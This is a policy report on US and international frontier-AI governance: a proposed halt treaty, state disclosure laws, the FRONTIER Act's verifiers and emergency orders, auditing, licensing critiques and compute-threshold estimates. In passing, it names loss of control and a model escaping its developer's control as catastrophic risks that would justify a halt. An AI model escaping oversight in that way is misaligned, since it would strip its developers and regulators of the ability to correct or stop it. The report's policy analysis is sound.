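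To address the problem of trust, both MIRI papers cite the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces. Under the draft, neither country would have to believe the other's declarations, because each would run its own verification program and receive everything the technical body collected. START shows that hostile governments can accept inspectors, but both sides already understood what nuclear weapons could do. The United States and China have not reached a common view of superintelligence.

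Another concern is that a government could misuse its domestic powers to track chips and interview researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument will mainly persuade readers who already expect superintelligence to arrive without a treaty.

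### Where diplomacy stands

International talks are still far from a limit on training. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Governments could include a compute limit in these baselines, but he left the content to them.

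Guterres made the first of these appeals at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. According to the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua reports that in the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action, they asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed regional pools of chips that countries could share. Inspectors could check pooled chips more easily than scattered ones, so wider access doesn't have to conflict with a limit on training.

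Separately, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in late September that the United States and China would continue a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but only because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," CBS News reported.

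Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to produce a system for the two governments to notify each other of incidents, not comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. MIRI's staged plan puts a secure channel and advance notice of major training runs well before any limit. The September agreement does not include advance notice.

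Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent's view that China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If China succeeds, inspectors would have to monitor a second major supply chain, which would require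 China's cooperation.

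## The case for regulating companies through disclosure and audits

Many people who take the risks of frontier AI seriously want disclosure and audits, not a licensing authority or a treaty. They would let companies train and release models without asking permission, but require the few largest developers to publish how they manage risks, report what goes wrong and open their records to outside inspectors. Some would also let the government stop a model in an emergency. This approach has done better in legislatures than licensing, and the three state laws and the leading House bill follow it.

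### Why regulate the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should place duties on large AI companies, because much of the danger doesn't come from the properties of any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such failures. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover these failures.

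Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a company might have a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable when tested separately. A company might also use its best model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it. The risk would then depend partly on the staff, software and other models involved, and a rule triggered only by release would never apply.

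Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's failure can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. An AI model's risk can also change after release, as developers keep modifying it and attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Supervising the company also avoids having to define a "new model," which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. Instead, the company could regularly report any major new abilities it has found in whatever it is training, storing or running.

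As an illustration, they would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They expect such a figure to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. If a developer learns to train models with a tenth of the compute, it drops below a fixed compute threshold, but a spending rule still covers it unless it also cuts its budget. They are wary of basing coverage on dangerous abilities, because companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

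A developer could try to split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the trick would be obvious. If dangerous abilities become cheap enough for small firms, they would still want special rules for the largest developers and heavy investment in defenses, but they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. A spending trigger therefore shares a weakness with licensing above a compute threshold: both depend on the most dangerous models coming from developers with large resources.

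Their argument is also compatible with licensing. They list possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licenses of the nuclear industry, without choosing among them. The case for starting with disclosure depends on the further claim that nobody yet knows which properties of a model are dangerous or how to measure them. If that is right, officials need evidence from inside the companies before they can write sensible license conditions. Supporters of licensing answer that the evidence may arrive too late.

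### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 was the first of the state laws. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while SB 53 was still a bill, lists its main requirements. Companies must publish their safety policies, disclose their risk analyses and report safety incidents within 15 days. They must also share internal assessments confidentially with the state and follow rules that protect whistleblowers. Companies can be fined for violations.

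New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and it adds the disclosure statement on owners and contacts described earlier. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls these audits the law's main distinguishing feature.

All three laws combine the two kinds of trigger, so a developer's revenue brings heavier duties only if the developer has also crossed a compute threshold. The laws also let developers choose most of their own precautions. Once a company has published its safety plan, the public can compare its conduct with its promises, and in Illinois an auditor with access to the company's internal information will do the same. However, a company can comply fully with its plan even if the plan is weak.

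### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, 2026). It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June, which *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) links to the state laws. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers above it in the table (US House of Representatives, 2026).

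| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular reports on risks from internal use; registration |
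| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The spending figures include affiliates, so a company can't as easily avoid the tiers by splitting up. But entry to the first tier still depends on compute. A company that spent $20 billion and kept every model at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so even with the spending tiers, capable models could fall below the threshold as algorithms become more efficient.

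Large developers would need a current registration to develop or operate a frontier model. This registration is similar to New York's disclosure statement and is not a license. The penalty for operating without it would be $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for most other violations.

The bill would license auditors rather than developers. A group that wants to become an "independent verification organization" would submit its proposed tests and methods to the Under Secretary. To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the group was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was good enough. Each very large developer would have to hire one of these verifiers and give it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.

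The verifier would send each report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the verifier later learned something that overturned its earlier finding, it would have seven days to report that. An unfavorable report wouldn't by itself take a model off the market, though the Under Secretary would write rules on when a developer must take corrective action.

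Under the bill, a verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could defend itself by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a reason to document the problems they find. But the developer chooses which verifier to hire, and victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill relies on the threat of losing the license to keep verifiers honest.

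If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. This power would cover training and internal use as well as release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

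Unlike under licensing, a developer could proceed until someone found a danger. The government would then have to keep proving its case for as long as it wanted the work halted.

When the bill's limits on state AI laws appeared in the June draft, more than 200 state lawmakers, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the limits, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

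Trahan's revised November outline would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, so she may not need him to get a bill through the House, but she would have to reintroduce it.

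### What the developers propose

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), recommends "reverse federalism," in which Congress turns the common features of the state laws into a national rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that Congress would then stop the states from making their own rules. OpenAI would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates frontier models, and have it measure recursive self-improvement.

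Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* the same month. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. It also suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on what models can do, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up research in ways that make the other three worse. An outside evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report, including any disagreement with its conclusions.

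The framework gives lawmakers several options for stopping a dangerous model. One would let an agency forbid a company from releasing further models if the company's evaluator hadn't had enough time or access to do a proper evaluation. Another would require the agency to go to court first.

The draft bill that Anthropic began showing to members of Congress in the autumn takes the second route and uses the court test and levels of harm described earlier. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a halt would also require that the danger come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth danger in the framework, would not by itself justify a halt.

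Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Both bills define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and both require the risk to be imminent. But under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the order afterward, while under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge agreed. If a model were already helping someone carry out an attack, even a few days' delay could matter a great deal.

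Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both constrain the government as well as companies. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower version of this rule, which makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting what the government can do to its products, and it recently went through a halt that had no dedicated procedure. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the company suspended access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of federal export controls, which the government lifted on June 30.

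### Who decides what is safe enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks most of these plans lack the most important element, a requirement that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal includes this requirement. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments over the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI wants the government to set mandatory standards and test models against them before release. It also wants the government to do the independent checking at first, because no private industry capable of it exists yet.

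The criticism fits the state laws well but is too strong if applied to the FRONTIER Act. Fathom, the organization that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, points out that the bill sets one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and holds both developers and verifiers to it. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, defends leaving the details to verifiers, since technical rules written into a statute would soon be out of date. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks.

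But the bill's standard is loose. It treats mitigation as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $100 billion in benefits, with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass, though most people wouldn't accept a power plant on those terms. Another verifier might put the chance at 15 percent, which raises the expected damage to $150 billion, and the same model would fail. The standard comes from outside the company, as ARI wants, but it leaves most of the judgment to the verifier.

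An article in Lawfare discusses another arrangement, which the executive branch is considering. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organization, which writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. Members could appeal to the agency and then to federal court. This would produce common standards faster than Congress could, but critics worry that the industry would capture the organization.

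### What an auditor can check

An audit can check whether a company has followed its own framework or judge whether that framework is good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly compliance audit would do the first for large developers, and a licensed verifier would do the second for very large developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors do both, by verifying a company's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices.

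Their auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, for much the same reasons that Ball and Ramakrishnan give. They would need to interview staff and have access to the models' internal workings, training processes, compute allocation records, and minutes and other governance records. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few members of the audit team would read it under strict confidentiality.

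Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which measure how far an audit's conclusions can be trusted. The first level is the best that current practice achieves. Auditors at this level depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential material and assess the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth.

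An audit today could therefore catch a company that had neglected its safety plan, but it couldn't guarantee that the company wasn't hiding a model or a test result. This is a serious limit if the reason for auditing is that developers can't be trusted to check themselves. Whistleblower protections help, because employees may know about things that auditors never see.

A correct audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers frequently change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues recommend keeping periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's management and safety culture, and adding automated monitoring and a new review after any major release or incident. Illinois's yearly audits are better suited to reviewing management and safety culture than to tracking changes in models. The FRONTIER Act comes closer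 to the paper's design, since its verifiers would have to report when new information invalidated an earlier finding.

An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, and developers have a reason to choose lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways to fund audits. They also want an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government could rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their auditors, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

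The paper also lists a shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems, even though Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and so has reason to be optimistic about the field. The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage by delaying the duty to hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. If no group qualified, the largest developers would never have to hire one.

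## The case against licenses and compute thresholds

Licensing bills and the lighter disclosure laws both use training compute to decide which developers to cover, so doubts about whether compute indicates danger apply to both. Other objections apply mainly to licenses. Critics say that licenses protect the largest companies from competition, that requiring permission to publish a model may violate the First Amendment, and that limits in one country let rival countries take the lead.

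### Compute as a guide to danger

Later papers on compute thresholds, including some that defend them, often cite *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. Hooker found that none of the policies using a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 had justified that number over a larger or smaller one. She concluded that the thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk.

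Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat large ones. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But the laws measure compute in operations, not parameters. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one, so the leaderboard probably exaggerates how poorly compute predicts ability. Hooker has stronger evidence in cleaner training data and in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Both reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given ability.

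She also stresses how much developers can improve a model after training. The model can generate many answers and keep the best, reason step by step, use tools or search a library of documents, and little or none of this adds to its training compute. Regulators can't use scaling laws to decide where to put the threshold, because those laws forecast prediction error, not dangerous abilities. Skill at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve as compute grew, but other abilities have been erratic.

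President Biden's order applied its lower biology threshold only to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping that data just under half of the training total. Hooker also objects that, under a compute threshold, two models with equal training compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

Several of her predictions have held. She expected the largest systems to keep growing, at least for a while. No model in use had passed 10^26 operations when she wrote, and by May 2026 CSIS had counted three. Her warning about inference compute also looks right. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), extra computation at the time of use could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference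 compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer can change an existing model with very little extra compute.

Hooker also feared that a threshold could be set so high that it had no practical effect. 10^26 is close to that now, with three known models above it, but it may soon cover too many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. CSIS counts about eighteen models above 10^25, so the number would have to grow ninefold to reach 165, or less because the count misses undisclosed models. Hooker also suggested that the next big gain in efficiency would require an entirely different design, but efficiency has kept improving and the leading models are still deep neural networks.

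Even people who want a halt accept part of her argument. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, concedes that if governments controlled only compute, progress would continue through data and algorithms. He cites a finding that researchers used less computing capacity than eight H100s provide to develop around half of the innovations in two well-known models. He proposes restricting the research too, and lists 28 ways to check compliance, including employee-monitoring software, sting operations and lie detectors. An opponent could fairly argue that governments shouldn't start with a compute rule that needs this much additional enforcement.

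Defenders of thresholds want regulators to use other tools alongside compute. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), for example, says that tests of a model's abilities should supplement thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that mistakes do little harm when developers only have to register, because the developer of a harmless model just does some extra paperwork.

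That last defense doesn't apply to licensing. The developer of a harmless model above a licensing threshold may have to wait months for a license. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* itself calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a government restricts how companies deploy models.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for specific risks. This could work for audits or release licenses, but it would be little use for a training license, which is granted before there is a model to test.

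### Who can afford a license

In 2023, the week Sam Altman endorsed licensing in the Senate, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* called the idea his "regulatory moat." The complaint is that a license costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, because both need lawyers, security staff and people to run the required tests, and those costs don't shrink with the company.

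Delay may hurt small companies more than fees do. The opinion newsletter amuse compares a firm with $5 billion in revenue to a lab of 12 engineers that has a better training run. The firm can withstand a delay and keep a scarce assessor on retainer, but the lab can't do either. If officials stop the lab's work, its investors leave and its engineers take other jobs, so the lab might gain nothing by winning at the end of S. 5616's nine months of reviews and appeals.

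Officials also have reason to be slow, because people blame an agency for approving a harmful product but rarely notice when a useful one never appears. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* cites the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a warning, arguing that its caution over several promising medicines harmed patients. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* predicts that a licensing system would come to protect the companies already in the market.

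A release license could even increase those companies' advantage. Encode, an AI policy group, quotes the objection that barriers to release lengthen the period when a company has an advanced model that outside experts can't examine. The company can still use the model internally during that time.

The Sanders–Casar bill would let officials order developers to modify or disable a dangerous system. Open-weight developers couldn't obey such an order because they don't control the copies. For them, a license with that condition amounts to a ban, and start-ups that build on free models would lose those models.

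In July 2026, Nvidia organized an open letter against possible federal limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention, and that Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not sign. This fits the suspicion that closed developers stand to gain from restrictions. Nvidia also has an interest, since it sells chips to people who run open models.

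Supporters of licensing can reply that most start-ups never come near the threshold. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 would cost about $100 million, and a company that can spend that much on one run can probably afford lawyers. But a run at the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10^25 would cost only about $10 million, which many start-ups could afford.

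The FRONTIER Act deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, for which the newsletter amuse gives it credit. amuse also recommends that Congress require published waiting times and written reasons for every rejection, and consider letting developers take valid results from one assessor to another. A licensing agency could also adopt the first two measures.

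Formal rules may also be fairer than ad hoc decisions. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, TheZvi supports formal review of the leading labs' biggest models and cites policy analyst Neil Chilson's point that arbitrary, informal decisions can favor insiders even more than regulation does.

However, if small companies are exempt and the lab of 12 engineers really does have a much better method, it might build a dangerous model that nobody would review. Exemptions based on size don't help at all with open weights. Supporters have to defend the result directly, by arguing that nobody should publish the weights of a model dangerous enough to need a recall.

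### Permission to publish

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government requires permission before someone can speak. Defamation and obscenity laws instead punish unlawful speech afterward. According to Encode, technology policy analyst Adam Thierer believes that government control over model releases could violate the principle against prior restraint.

The closest precedent is from the early 1990s, when the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that an appeals panel found the publishing restrictions unconstitutional in 1999, but that the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing it never completed, leaving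 no final appellate ruling.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this history to model licensing. MIRI, where Scher works, now publishes the paper as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and calls it a starting point because the subject is outside its team's expertise. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, on the grounds that the model amplifies human speech.

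They still think a licensing law could survive. A court would probably treat it as an administrative prior restraint, which the Constitution allows if the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal. A safety test that ignored the content of speech would need only a substantial relation to an important government interest. A test for particular text, such as instructions for a biological weapon, might face the stricter requirement of being narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

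The Supreme Court has accepted national security as such an interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that they planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons would fit that precedent, but that some courts may find loss of control too abstract.

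The government's duty to justify a refusal is a problem for supporters of licensing, who want developers to prove that their models are safe. If officials have to prove danger instead, a license begins to resemble the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. A ban is even more vulnerable to legal challenge. Mark and Scher warn that an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only to prevent "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The Sanders–Casar pause could be treated as such a moratorium.

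Judges have found that standard met before. In 1979, a district court stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing what it presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another publication printed the sources. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear weapon could do, and that no comparable AI disaster had occurred when they wrote.

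TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) is much less accommodating and dismisses the idea that a chatbot's words might not be speech. It cites a long line of Supreme Court cases protecting disturbing expression, including flag burning and lies about military honors. If courts agree, a license that requires developers to change what a model may say would face the stricter standard from the start. The Cato Institute (2026) also fears that an approval agency would punish companies the administration disliked.

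In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for them either way. That seems prudent, since a court could strike down the whole licensing system if lawmakers guess wrong.

Switching to disclosure requirements wouldn't remove the constitutional problem. Laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act compel companies to publish information, and LawAI warns that they can also face First Amendment scrutiny.

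### Rivals abroad and benefits at home

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that China won't stop developing advanced AI if the United States does, so a ban would damage the American economy and national security without removing the danger. He adds that Americans would give up lower costs and medical and scientific advances. Castro regards the benefits of AI as tangible and many of the worst risks as speculative.

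The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the arrangement covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks instead of a compute threshold.

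The order's clause against licensing states only that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still create a license, and agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's actions already amount to a licensing system.

ITIF's argument is strongest against the Sanders–Casar pause, which has no fixed end, and weaker against a release license with a deadline. If the American lead is a year, a 90-day review would use up at most a quarter of it, and the developer could train its next model in the meantime. If the lead is six months, as MIRI estimates, the review could use up half. A release license could also cover Chinese companies that sell models in the United States, whereas an American training license wouldn't cover their training runs in China.

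The bill's sponsors answer the point about China with a provision that, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence. But the bill doesn't make the American pause depend on China agreeing to one.

The two sides also disagree about whether winning the AI race would be an advantage. ITIF assumes that the country with the best AI becomes richer and safer. Sanders and MIRI expect the winner to lose control of a superintelligence, so they see no benefit in getting there first. On delayed benefits, supporters can say that a medical discovery that comes a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterward, though it doesn't help the people who died during the delay.

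### What opponents would rely on

Most opponents still want some law to apply to AI. Coleman (2026), in slides for a Kentucky legislative committee, advises lawmakers to avoid special regimes for AI and use existing laws on defamation, fraud, consumer protection and discrimination. These laws apply to the harm itself, regardless of how much compute went into the model. AEI admits that what it calls a bottom-up process would be slower and messier than licensing, but prefers it because it would adapt as the technology changed.

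The executive order partly follows this approach by directing the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which punishes harmful use without restricting development. Prosecutors can bring such cases even when the criminal used an open-weight model. But they have to find the culprit, who may be abroad, and they usually act after the damage is done.

The order also directs federal agencies to expand AI tools that defend computer systems and to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get them. A new clearinghouse would coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. This is a sensible response to cyberattacks, because a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it. The approach is less useful against a new pathogen, because researchers can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software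 patch. Early access for defenders depends on developers choosing to take part.

Liability would let victims sue, which would give developers a reason to guard against dangers that no regulator has thought of. Officials also wouldn't have to judge a model in advance. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues, however, that liability depends on a company being able to pay for the harm afterward. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, so it could probably pay for a disaster that cost $1 billion. But no company could compensate the victims of a global catastrophe, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The article therefore calls for both liability and licensing.

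## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that developers need less training compute each year to reach a given ability, but they disagree about how much less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer needs a third as much after one year and a ninth after two. Published estimates range from a factor of about 2 a year to about 60. At the top of that range, a new threshold would be out of date within months.

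### Matching old models and building better ones

Better methods and data let a company at the frontier build a more capable model than any before it without using more compute. They also let other companies match an existing model with less compute than the original took. People often call both "algorithmic progress," but the second kind, catch-up progress, can be much faster than the first.

Catch-up is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier. A researcher notes how much compute went into the first model to reach some level of ability, then looks for later models that reached it with less. To measure progress at the frontier, researchers have to estimate how much compute a developer would have needed to build today's best model with older methods, usually by training small models with those methods and extrapolating.

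Followers have several advantages over the first developer to reach an ability. They know it can be reached, they often know roughly how the leader did it, and they can distill the leader's model, which can greatly reduce the compute they need. According to a review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute. But a developer can't distill an ability that no existing model has, so distillation helps followers much more than developers at the frontier.

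Catch-up progress usually matters more than frontier progress for a compute threshold. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can help someone design a pathogen. Its developer crossed the American threshold of 10^26, so officials had a reason to examine it. The threshold fails when somebody else builds an equally dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and the rate of catch-up determines how soon that happens. Frontier progress matters if a leading developer could build a model with a new dangerous ability without crossing the threshold. That is a real possibility, since CSIS found only three models above 10^26.

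### Estimates from past models

The most familiar estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study measured ability by loss, the error a model makes when it predicts the next token, and estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same loss. The compute needed halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of roughly 22,000 in total.

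Newer models had both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to tell from historical data how much each contributed. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. One of its authors, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, now calls that assumption clearly false and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. The study left out everything developers do after pre-training, and its data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

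Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so the paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by multiplying its compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, the paper uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so differences in their scores should come from compute. With k fixed at 0.168, the paper calculates b for other models and finds that it rose by 0.297 a year among those at the frontier. The compute needed for a constant C therefore falls each year by a factor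 of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A small error in k changes this result a lot, and only twelve models determine k. Using only the second Llama generation gives about 4 times a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also excluded models they knew were distilled, which makes sense for studying the frontier but leaves out one of the main ways followers catch up.

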